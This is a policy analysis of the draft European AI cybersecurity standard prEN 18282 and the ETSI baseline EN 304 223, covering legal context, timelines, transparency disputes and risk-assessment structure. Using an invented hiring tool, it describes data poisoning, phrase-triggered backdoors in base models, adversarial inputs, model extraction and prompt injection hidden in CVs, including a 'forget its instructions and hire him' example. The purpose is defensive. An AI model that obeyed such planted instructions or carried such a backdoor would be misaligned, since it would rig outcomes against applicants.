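# The draft European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI systems (prEN 18282)

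## What the AI Act requires and where the draft standard stands

prEN 18282 is a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards organisations that the European Union recognises, sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026 ("prEN" marks a European standard still in draft). Its purpose is to give companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU a technical way to meet Article 15(5) of the AI Act, the paragraph that deals with attackers. A free preview on a standards shop's page, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows the contents list, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. The requirements themselves, in clauses 5 to 12, come only with the purchased copy.

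### High-risk systems and harmonised standards

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety part of a product covered by other EU safety law, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because of its use in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III to the Act, which include biometrics, education, employment and policing.

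A tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates is high-risk, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. The software company that develops the tool and markets it under its own name is the "provider", and an employer who uses it is a "deployer". Most of the technical duties fall on the provider. Articles 9 to 15 set them out: risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

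Those articles specify the results required but not the methods for achieving them. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without specifying a number or a test. EU product law has worked this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Legislators write "essential requirements", and standards organisations supply the technical detail in harmonised standards, which they draft at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities initially assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

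A cited standard is very useful to the company with the hiring tool, which can then show that it did what the standard prescribes. Otherwise the company has to build its own argument that its defences are appropriate, and an authority may disagree after the tool is on sale. The company can still take another route, since harmonised standards are voluntary.

For some products, the standard also affects who may assess compliance. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk biometric system may assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. The hiring tool's provider assesses itself either way. Under Article 42 of the same text, certification under an EU cybersecurity scheme is a separate way to gain a presumption of conformity with the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

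### Article 15(5), part by part

The first of the paragraph's three sentences requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Resilient systems need not be immune to attack, and the draft standard's introduction likewise acknowledges that nobody can fully eliminate AI-specific risks. The words "third parties" exclude the provider's own mistakes. If the hiring tool ranks people badly because the company collected poor data, the provisions on data and robustness apply instead. Some cases are harder to classify. An applicant who doctors a CV to fool the tool has permission to upload a CV, though surely not to rig the ranking, and the text does not settle which of these determines whether the applicant is "unauthorised".

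The second sentence requires technical solutions appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks, so there is no single level of security that every high-risk system must reach. A hiring tool with a public upload form faces different attackers from a diagnostic system inside a hospital network, and the provider must assess that difference and be able to justify its assessment. Article 15(1) requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life cycle, so the provider must keep assessing the risks after the system is sold.

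Only the third sentence is specific to AI. It requires solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. "Where appropriate" lets a provider leave out a measure for good reason, and "include" means the list is not exhaustive. Prompt injection, for example, is not listed, although prEN 18282 defines it.

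The first sentence is not limited to AI in this way, which affects what the draft covers. If an intruder steals an administrator's password and rewrites the ranking by hand, a third party has altered the tool's outputs by exploiting a vulnerability, even though the attack involved no machine learning.

### The attacks on the list

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker manipulates the data from which a model learns. Suppose the hiring tool retrains each month on recruiters' past decisions. An attacker could add a few hundred invented applicants to that record, all marked as hired and all with the same obscure certificate, so that the model learns to favour the certificate. Article 15(5) mentions only training data. The definition in the iTeh Standards preview also covers data that a system retrieves or uses while running, such as a doctored reference document that the tool consults when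 it scores a candidate.

The same record can illustrate the five verbs in Article 15(5). To prevent an attack, the company would restrict who can write to the record. It would detect an attack by noticing the odd cluster of certificates, and might respond by suspending retraining. To resolve the problem, it would delete the false entries and train again. To control the damage over time, it could, for instance, cap how far any one month's data can shift the ranking.

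Model poisoning is tampering with the model itself. The Act mentions pre-trained components, which are ready-made models that many providers build on. The draft's definition adds the model's parameters, its architecture and the training process. If the company builds its tool on a free language model that somebody has altered, the tool may contain a backdoor. The tool would then work normally until an application contains a certain phrase, and rank that application first.

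Model evasion manipulates the input without changing the training data or the model. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a large and unwanted change in behaviour. The draft gives the example of a noise pattern that misleads an image recogniser. An applicant might discover that swapping a few words for synonyms, which no human reader would care about, moves their application up thirty places in the hiring tool's ranking.

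Confidentiality attacks extract information from a system. Model inversion reconstructs training data from the model's outputs, membership inference determines whether a particular person's record was in that data, and model extraction copies the model. For example, a rival could copy a CV-scoring model by submitting thousands of invented CVs and training its own model on the scores. These attacks fit the first sentence of Article 15(5) poorly, since copying a model does not alter its use, outputs or performance. The draft's definition of cybersecurity closes that gap because it comes from Recital 76 of the Act, which also covers attempts to compromise a system's security properties.

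A model flaw is an exploitable weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation, and it exists whether or not anyone attacks it. If the hiring tool reads only the first three pages of an application, for example, a candidate can put a damaging detail on page four.

### From the Commission's request to the draft

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act. Two years later it replaced that request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which lists ten subjects. Item 8 is cybersecurity, and the standard must cover "comprehensively" all the elements of Article 15(5) and take due account of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general product-security law.

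Some of the request's general conditions will matter more in practice than item 8. Where applicable, each standard must contain test methods and objectively verifiable criteria. It must also reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. Providers therefore do not have to implement defences that exist only in research papers, even though attacks found only in such papers may work.

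The draft's scope predates this request. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, a page from the British standards body BSI, reproduces the proposal that started the project. The proposers worked from a May 2022 draft of the Commission's request and a March 2024 version of the Act. Item 8 of that draft request also covered attempts to exploit weaknesses in a system's digital assets "or the underlying ICT infrastructure", meaning the ordinary computers, networks and software around the AI. The proposers left the infrastructure out of their scope and copied the third sentence of Article 15(5) nearly word for word. The May 2026 draft uses the same text for its scope. The only real addition to the law is the scope's last sentence, under which the document is to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a given solution adequately achieves its goal.

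According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page from the German standards body DIN, the draft addresses cybersecurity specifically for AI systems "and not conventional cybersecurity". The draft's introduction also places requirements such as access control and patching outside its scope, but says they still apply.

The draft is narrower than Article 15(5), the paragraph it supports. The Commission's request permits this if an annex to the standard states which legal requirements the standard does not cover. The draft has such an annex, Annex ZA, but it is in the paid part of the document. Judging by the scope alone, a provider who follows only prEN 18282 would probably gain the presumption of conformity for the AI-specific part of Article 15(5), but would need another way to show that the system is protected against attacks that are not specific to AI, such as theft of the administrator's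 password.

The draft comes from Working Group 5 of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. The group's title is "Joint standardization on cybersecurity for AI systems", and DS, the Danish standards body, holds its secretariat. DIN dates the start of the project to 2 October 2024. For certain subjects, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to take account, where appropriate, of work by ETSI, the third European standards organisation, and it listed item 8 first. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers and advisers. They comment on drafts but do not write them.

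Working Group 5's draft does not set up its own risk management process. Its methods feed into the provider's general risk management process, which a separate standard, prEN 18228, covers. According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview, that standard was also unfinished in July 2026, as were the drafts on logging, transparency, human oversight and data quality.

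### A late draft and a later law

The catalogue entry at iTeh Standards gives 27 August 2025 as the planned date for submitting the draft to public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments and vote. It was submitted on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. Even the original plan was unrealistic, since the Commission wanted the finished standards by 31 August 2025, four days after the enquiry was due to begin. The forecast publication date is now 12 January 2027.

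National comment periods ran for about two months and ended in July 2026, on slightly different days:

| Country | Comments open | Comments close |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 10 May | 9 July |
| Lithuania | 15 May | 14 July |
| Germany | 15 May | 15 July |

The Finnish dates come from SFS's *prEN 18282* (2026), the Lithuanian dates from the national projects portal in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the German dates from DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which lists the German period as opening when the draft is published. The Serbian entry, ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 6 July for the close of the enquiry (stage 40.60).

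None of these catalogues shows how the national bodies voted. In November 2026, DIN's project page still listed only the May draft. Most likely, the enquiry has closed and Working Group 5 is dealing with the comments, but no public record confirms this.

On 7 May 2026, the day the draft went out, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone the high-risk rules. The agreement became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus. Parliament passed the text on 16 June, the Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including cybersecurity requirements* (2026). For Annex III systems such as the hiring tool, the main obligations now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products under other EU safety law, the date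 is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the Annex III duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

The new dates are fixed, so providers cannot count on a further delay if the standard slips again.

### What must happen before the draft has legal effect

prEN 18282 currently has no legal effect. Working Group 5 first has to deal with the comments from the enquiry. Normally, the national bodies then hold a formal vote, which is followed by ratification. In October 2025, however, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional package to speed up the AI standards, which they wanted available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main measures. A small group of experts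 already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard with a positive enquiry result could skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC did not name the six drafts.

If the standard is published without the vote, JTC 21 will address the comments from the enquiry only in the next version, which it is to start work on immediately after publication. For example, if national bodies complained last summer that a testing clause was too vague and the draft passed anyway, the first edition would still contain that clause. Providers would then design their products around a text that JTC 21 was already revising.

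The formal vote can be omitted, but this is not automatic. The first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, seems to have had one. Its catalogue page, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a vote on formal approval closed in June 2026.

After publication, the Commission will assess the standard itself. It has decided to use staff from its AI Office, supported by its Joint Research Centre, and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests must be reproducible, and its requirements must concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence. The draft could have difficulty meeting the first criterion because it allows providers to justify alternative measures. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts against the same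 criteria and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission may respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

EN 18286 gives some idea of how long prEN 18282 might take. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC expected to open the enquiry on EN 18286 within weeks. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Adoption therefore came roughly eight months after the enquiry, and citation three months after that. The forecast for prEN 18282 also allows eight months from enquiry to publication,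 so publication in January 2027 looks plausible. If citation again took three months, it would come in April 2027, between seven and eight months before the rules apply to the hiring tool.

This estimate is probably optimistic. prEN 18282 leaves more room for disagreement than EN 18286, because it has to supply criteria for whether a defence against an attack is good enough, while EN 18286 deals with how a company organises itself. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, only 47 days after the forecast publication date. A longer delay might require the Commission to extend the request, as it did when it replaced the first one in 2025.

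If the standard fails, Article 41 of the AI Act provides a substitute. The European Commission can adopt "common specifications", technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning any at that stage. It said guidance could fill any gaps caused by delay, and that it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards did not meet the requirements. Guidance would help the hiring tool's provider interpret Article 15(5), but it would not give the presumption of conformity.

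### The dispute over access

DIN sells the draft from €149.80, and anyone may comment on it during the enquiry through a national standards body. Most of the papers behind it, including the agendas and minutes, are not public, and neither are the names of the drafters' employers. Under the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC, working documents should not leave the bodies that take part in the work. Under their code of conduct, experts who use information from outside the official minutes should not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent.

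Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. When she opened her inquiry that September, she summarised the group's concerns that outsiders could not see who sat on JTC 21 or whose interests they represented, and that, in its view, big technology companies prevailed. The group relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

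The Commission accepted that the first judgment obliges it to monitor the drafting in detail and to check the final drafts before it cites them. It argued that the second judgment does not apply to standards still in development. It said that a standard has no legal effects and is not part of EU law until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and that disclosing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, saying they would exclude the companies that build AI systems and much of the expertise. To show that interests were balanced, it pointed to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Outsiders cannot check the survey results because they are on the committee's password-protected platform.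 Classing experts as "independent" also does little to answer the complainant, who wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho agreed that the Court's ruling on disclosure covered only finished standards (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). But she considered the question of minutes and participant lists still open, whereas the Commission had treated it as answered. She closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and subjects their standards to a meaningful review before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

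The European Ombudsman nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press CEN and CENELEC for more openness and made several suggestions, which her office publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). These suggestions do not bind the Commission, let alone the two standards bodies, which are private organisations. On the Commission's reading of the law, the public can claim access to the text of prEN 18282 only once it is cited in the Official Journal, long after the chance to comment on the first edition has passed.

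## The case for assessing AI-specific risks and justifying each measure

prEN 18282 sets out a sequence of decisions for the provider of a high-risk system. The provider describes the system and its surroundings, looks for weaknesses, works out who could exploit them, decides which of the resulting risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and writes the reasoning down. It is hard to judge from outside how strict each step is, since only the headings of clauses 5 to 12 are free to read. But the headings, definitions and introduction in the iTeh Standards preview all suggest the same approach. The standard fixes the questions that every provider must answer, and the provider keeps much of the choice of defences.

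### Why the choice of technique stays open

Defences for AI models are less mature than defences for ordinary software. Training a model to withstand doctored inputs is much less reliable than encrypting a disk with a well-tested method, and the same training may not suit a different kind of model. The draft's introduction acknowledges that techniques are still evolving and are not equally mature or available for every type of system.

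If the standard required a particular input filter and researchers found a way around it a year later, providers who wanted the presumption of conformity would have to keep running the filter until JTC 21 revised the text. That could take a while, since the first edition is forecast to take 27 months from the start of the project to publication. A standard that instead set a goal, such as that the model should not obey instructions hidden in a job application, would still apply if any one filter failed.

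High-risk systems also differ too much for a single list of defences to suit them all. Limiting queries per user makes sense for a model that anyone on the internet can use, but not for one inside a lift controller, which has no such users.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, argued for a similar approach before the Act was final. In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), it analysed Article 15 as the Commission had proposed it and concluded that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to the model inside it. In the JRC's view, providers should therefore assess the security risks of the system's design, then combine established security practice with AI-specific controls, and continue to do both over time. The JRC accepted that state-of-the-art methods for securing models have limits,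 but considered that a system could still comply if measures outside the model dealt with the risks effectively.

For a hiring tool, such a measure might be having a recruiter read every application that the tool ranks near the top. A manipulated CV could still fool the model, but it would be less likely to win an interview. The best argument for the draft's approach is probably that, if nobody can fully secure the model, a standard that demanded a secure model would be impossible to meet. The assessment then has to cover the whole system, and systems vary a great deal. The draft applies this idea more narrowly than the JRC did, because it leaves conventional cybersecurity to other rules.

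The JRC's 2024 policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which gives its authors' views and not the Commission's, applied the same reasoning to the standards themselves. It said that a main objective should be to define essential requirements for a security risk assessment and a mitigation plan. It added that standards might not be able to mandate concrete measures in advance for every system, but could still set security objectives and specify how to test whether systems meet them.

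The European Commission's formal request for the standards is compatible with this view. It describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based. Where a standard cannot consider every intended purpose, it must at least cover a range of technical solutions that the manufacturer can assess and implement for its own system. Working Group 5 therefore had good reason to leave the choice of technique open, but much less reason to leave open the criteria for judging that choice, since the same request calls for objectively verifiable criteria.

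### An illustration: from circumstances to accepted risks

The hiring tool can illustrate the sequence. Suppose its provider downloaded an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on several years of recruiters' decisions. The order of the steps, the headings and the definitions come from the draft, but the details of the tool and its risks are invented.

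Clause 5 sets out the framework, including the "required outcomes" and the relationship between threats, vulnerabilities and measures. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as the model's inability to reliably tell an applicant's self-description from an instruction. A threat is something that could exploit the weakness, such as an applicant who adds an instruction in white letters on a white page. The draft defines a measure as a technical or organisational action that addresses an identified risk or ensures compliance with a requirement. Deleting invisible text from CVs would be a technical measure, and telling recruiters to read the top applications would be an organisational one.

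In clause 6, the provider determines the "relevant circumstances", a phrase the Act uses but does not define. The draft defines circumstances as specific, short-term conditions that enable or shape risk, and uses "environment" for the long-term physical, digital and organisational factors. The hiring tool's environment would include its public upload form and the cloud service that hosts the model. A circumstance might be a week in which an employer advertises 300 jobs at once and its recruiters stop checking the ranking. The distinction is useful here because a measure that depends on human attention may fail in that week. But it departs from ordinary usage, in which a permanent public upload form would surely be a relevant circumstance. This probably does little harm, since clause 6 has a separate subclause on the system's scope and operational context.

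The provider also identifies the assets that need protection. Annex D, about two pages long, deals with AI-specific assets and is "normative", which means that anyone claiming to follow the standard has to apply it. It very likely covers training data and trained models, which an early draft of the Commission's request, reproduced by BSI, already gave as examples of such assets. For the hiring tool, the assets would include:

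- the downloaded model
- the record of recruiters' decisions
- the fine-tuned model
- the instructions that tell the model how to score
- the applications themselves.

Annexes A and B are "informative", so following them is optional. Annex A explains clauses 5 to 12 and gives examples of circumstances, threats, vulnerabilities and measures. Annex B recommends that companies set up a management system for AI, follow good software engineering practice when developing AI, and include AI in their information security management. These organisational controls are recommendations, probably because the Commission's criteria rule out requirements about a company's competence.

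The draft covers vulnerabilities in clause 7 before threats in clause 8, whereas risk assessments often start with the attacker. The draft's order helps a company that knows its own system better than it knows its potential attackers. The hiring tool's provider, for example, could list several weaknesses without identifying any attacker. It does not know what data the base model learned from. New recruiters' decisions enter the fine-tuning data unchecked. Employers receive exact numerical scores, which would help anyone trying to copy the model.

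A provider can find some less obvious entries for the list in the definitions. In a "model deserialization attack", someone hides malicious code in a model file, and the code runs when a user loads it. The hiring tool's provider would face this risk as soon as it downloaded the base model, before any applicant used the tool. An "operational vulnerability" is a weakness in the system's environment, configuration or use rather than in the model itself. One example is recruiters no longer checking the tool's ranking.

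Under clause 8, the provider identifies which attacks could exploit these weaknesses. The applicant with the white letters is an obvious example. Rob van der Veer's talk *AI and OWASP* (2024) includes a similar case, a fictional Java developer's cover letter that looks ordinary except for a line telling the model to forget its instructions and hire him. Van der Veer is a co-editor in Working Group 5, so the drafters were familiar with such attacks. Clauses 7 and 8 both end with a subclause that links vulnerabilities, threats and measures to one another, so a weakness with no corresponding threat or measure should be easy to spot.

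Under clause 9, the provider determines which risks are relevant and which it accepts. The draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a potential for loss or disruption, expressed as a combination of magnitude and probability. Suppose the tool ranks 10,000 applications a year and one applicant in 200 hides an instruction in the CV. If half of these 50 attempts succeed, 25 people a year get a rank they did not earn. A backdoor in the base model would be much less likely, but in the worst case it could corrupt all 10,000 results. If the provider estimates this chance at 1% a year, the expected number of corrupted results is 100, and the backdoor is the larger risk. At 0.1%, the expected number is 10, and the hidden instructions are the larger risk. The provider has little evidence for choosing between 1% and 0.1%, so its priorities depend on a guess.

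The definition also raises the question of whose losses count. A note to it describes threats that exploit an asset "and thereby cause harm to an organization", an idea taken from ISO/IEC 27000, an international vocabulary for information security. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The JRC paper warned that managing risks to an organisation's objectives is fundamentally different from managing risks to individuals, and that standards for the Act should address risks to individuals. If a rival copies the hiring tool's model, this hurts the provider badly and the applicants hardly at all, while a ranking rigged for one applicant mostly hurts the others. A provider that counted only its own losses would therefore protect the model better than it protected applicants.

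The draft contains a partial safeguard. Its introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, and clause 9.3 links the acceptance of cybersecurity risks to the risk control measures for the whole AI system. This fits the decision not to create a separate risk management system. The hiring tool's provider can assess the risk from hidden instructions alongside the risk that the tool unfairly ranks older applicants lower, and the same human review might reduce both risks. But the note about harm to an organisation remains, and Working Group 5 should change it.

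### Five attacks and five kinds of measure

The provider selects and implements measures under clause 10, which takes up about 12 of the 26 pages of requirements. The clause has one part for each of the Act's five categories, from data poisoning to model flaws, and each part has separate subclauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. A sixth part covers threats related to generative AI and is not divided in this way.

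The draft defines "detect" as a measure intended to identify attacks or attempted attacks. Detection can draw on monitoring, system behaviour, properties of the data or deviations from expected operation, and it can take place during training, deployment or use. The draft defines "control" as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of threats or attacks over time. It lets the system keep operating at an acceptable level of risk by reducing the spread, recurrence or wider impact of attacks. This definition is narrower than the usual one, since security professionals call almost any safeguard a control. The heading on model poisoning uses the term "impact limitation" for control. The definitions of "prevent", "respond" and "resolve" are in the paid part of the document.

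For a backdoor in the hiring tool's base model, the five kinds of measure might look like this:

| Kind of measure | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Download the model only from its original developer and check that the file is unaltered |
| Detect | Look for applications that rise sharply in the ranking because of a single phrase |
| Respond | Suspend the ranking and warn employers |
| Resolve | Replace the base model and repeat the fine-tuning |
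| Control | Never let the ranking alone decide who gets an interview |

The grid strengthens the argument about immature defences, because a provider who cannot reliably prevent an attack still has to consider how to notice it, stop it, repair the damage and limit the consequences. A standard that dealt only with prevention would rely entirely on the techniques that researchers break most often.

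Some cells of the grid make less sense than others. The draft has a subclause on resolving confidentiality attacks, but once a rival has copied a model, the provider cannot make it secret again, though it can change the model or go to court. "Respond" also fits model flaws poorly, because they exist whether or not anyone attacks. The 25 subclauses average a little under half a page each, which is enough for goals and a few options but hardly enough for a detailed technique with settings and limits. The wording of clause 10 may therefore be closer to the general approach in the introduction than its length suggests.

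### The practitioners' contribution

Some of this approach comes from outside the standards bodies. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. Its AI Exchange, which van der Veer founded and leads, is a public guide to threats against AI systems and the measures against them. The guide's "periodic table" links each threat to suitable measures, much as clauses 7, 8 and 10 of the draft are supposed to do.

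Van der Veer's slides sort threats by whether the attacker gets in through normal use of the system, during development, or by breaking into the running system. They also show conventional security alongside AI-specific measures. The draft follows the categories of Article 15(5) and covers only AI-specific measures.

OWASP has an official liaison with CEN and CENELEC, and van der Veer is its liaison officer. OWASP says it contributed 50 pages to standards for the AI Act through this liaison. In *OWASP's role in standardization*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board in February 2025 that Working Group 5 had approved the security standard and that it had gone to the Commission and the EU countries for consultation on 7 February. He proposed a publicity campaign on the theme that practitioners keep standards "practical and fair". OWASP's *AI Exchange* now advertises that it "shaped" the draft.

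These claims come from an organisation promoting its own work, and the draft's length gives some reason for caution. The draft has about 55 pages, including the contents list and bibliography, so 50 pages of OWASP text cannot have gone into it unchanged. However, prEN 18282 adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance standard to which OWASP also contributed. OWASP probably had a real influence, but nobody outside the committee can measure how much.

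OWASP was active again during the public enquiry. Its list of contributors credits 17 people with an "EU AI Act standard review in summer 2026", including employees of BNP Paribas, Capgemini, OpenAI and UBS. The same page does not include their comments. Their experience with real systems was presumably useful, but they were not an independent check on the draft because their project had helped to write it.

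### The four principles and the exception for unattainable techniques

The introduction contains four principles for interpreting the standard. Under Principle 1, it applies to high-risk AI systems, though providers of other systems can use it too. Under Principle 2, it covers only AI-specific cybersecurity risks and does not replace the rules on data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights. For instance, the hiring tool's provider could not use a successful security assessment to answer a discrimination complaint. Principle 4 sets the aim as "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" in line with the state of the art, not a guarantee against all possible attacks.

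Principle 3 matters most in practice. It lets a provider use alternative measures where a specific technique is not "reasonably attainable", if the provider can justify them in the technical documentation. The principle assumes that the standard names specific techniques, and it gives providers less freedom than they would have if they could choose among all possible defences.

For example, the hiring tool's provider might want to check the base model's training data for poisoning, but it can't because the developer published only the model's parameters. The provider could instead test how the model behaves, require human review of the top applications, and explain why these measures address the same risk.

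It is harder to say what should happen if a suitable technique exists but costs €200,000 and the provider has eight employees. The phrase "reasonably attainable" might well allow for cost, and the European Commission's request requires the standards to take into account costs to small and medium-sized companies. But a rigged ranking harms an applicant just as much whether the provider is large or small.

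The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) took a stricter view in its 2023 report. It warned that measures outside the model will not always be enough, and that some high-risk systems based on emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply at all. Principle 3 does not mention that possibility. On a strict reading, an alternative measure must still reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and a provider who cannot find one must not sell the system. On a lenient reading, the provider does what it can and records its reasons. The strict reading fits the Act better, because Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient and contains no exception for immature defences. The final text should state the strict reading explicitly.

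Principle 3 adds to the uncertainty by using the verb "can". According to the draft's note on the definition of an AI system, "can" expresses a possibility, whereas standards normally use "may" to give permission. Principle 3 also appears in the introduction, where standards do not normally put binding rules. If Working Group 5 wants the exception and its condition to bind providers, it needs to include both in clauses 5 to 12, and it may already have done so.

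The draft also has no normative references, which are other documents that a provider must follow to comply with this one. The Commission wanted drafters to avoid chains of such references, and their absence makes the standard easier to use. But it also means that no outside catalogue of defences or test methods is binding, so where clause 10 is vague, providers have to justify their own choices.

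### Can a provider justify doing very little?

A provider with little interest in security could go through every step and change almost nothing. The hiring tool's provider might decide that hidden instructions are a minor risk because recruiters read the applications anyway. It might estimate the chance of a backdoor at 0.1% and accept that risk. It might then declare that a good input filter is not reasonably attainable for a small company and, as an alternative measure, add a sentence to the user manual advising employers to be careful. The provider would make each of these decisions itself and also carry out the final assessment, because the hiring tool does not need an outside assessor.

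The 2024 JRC brief accepted that standards cannot prescribe measures for every system, but it called for requirements that clearly set out the criteria and priorities providers must observe. It described a large number of overly abstract or open requirements as highly counterproductive. The law offers little help in filling such gaps. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identified legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 itself.

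Defenders of the draft can point to clause 12, which has separate subclauses on documenting the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and measures and tests, and another on instructions for use. These match the earlier steps, so an inspector can trace the reasoning back from any measure, or from the lack of one. The provider in the example would have to write down that it relies on recruiters to read applications. If its description of the circumstances also mentioned weeks when recruiters have no time to do this, the file would contradict itself. If the description left those weeks out, an inspector could ask any large employer about them.

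The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to prepare this technical documentation before selling the system, keep it for ten years and hand it over when an authority makes a reasoned request. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover. A provider that accepted a risk for weak reasons would also have left written evidence of that decision, which could be very awkward after an attack.

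This reply addresses carelessness better than poor judgement. A company that has to list its vulnerabilities will probably find some it would otherwise have missed. But documenting a 0.1% estimate does not make it more accurate, and an authority may not read the file until years after the tool went on sale, if at all. Frequent use of Principle 3 would also make the standard less useful to honest providers, who would have to persuade an authority that their defences were good enough, much as they would without a standard.

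Much therefore depends on clause 11.9, on acceptance criteria. If it sets minimum test results that no justification can override, the provider in the example would fail when it tested its tool with hidden instructions. If providers may also set the minimums themselves, only an inspector who reads and disagrees with their documentation could stop them from justifying very little protection.

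## The case for a common baseline: ETSI EN 304 223 and the ISO/IEC guidance

A fixed list of duties makes it harder for a provider to justify doing very little. ETSI, the European standards organisation for information and communications technology, has published such a list, which is free to download. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets security provisions for AI systems in general, including generative AI. It does not distinguish high-risk systems from others, and it excludes only systems that academics build purely for research and will never deploy.

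### Why every system might need the same list

The AI Act classifies systems mostly by their purpose, but many security weaknesses come from how a system works. Suppose the hiring tool and a garden centre's customer chatbot both run on the same downloaded language model, and somebody has put a backdoor in it. Both products contain the backdoor, but Article 15(5) applies only to the hiring tool. If the chatbot can look up orders, an attacker might get customers' addresses from it, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems would not cover this.

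A common baseline also covers the companies that high-risk providers depend on. The hiring tool's provider can check that its copy of the base model is genuine only if the model's developer has published something to compare it with. A standard for providers of high-risk systems does not require the developer to publish this.

A fixed list also removes some guesswork. Under a baseline, the hiring tool's provider would have to evaluate the downloaded model even if it thought a backdoor was unlikely.

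When ETSI (2026) announced the standard on 14 January, it argued that defences must account for risks that AI brings and traditional software does not, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, called the standard a "common, rigorous foundation" for securing AI systems.

### From a British code to a European standard

EN 304 223 began as the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a voluntary code from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When DSIT consulted on the code, many respondents wanted more help putting it into practice, so the department commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads OWASP's list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. DSIT planned to submit both texts to ETSI and update the British versions to match whatever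 ETSI adopted. A company selling in both Britain and Europe would then have one list to follow. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British trade association techUK, names guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies as a second source for the standard.

ETSI published its version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December, after a three-month approval procedure. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. One definition still refers to expectations in "the voluntary Code", a phrase that makes sense only in the British original.

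### 13 principles and 72 provisions

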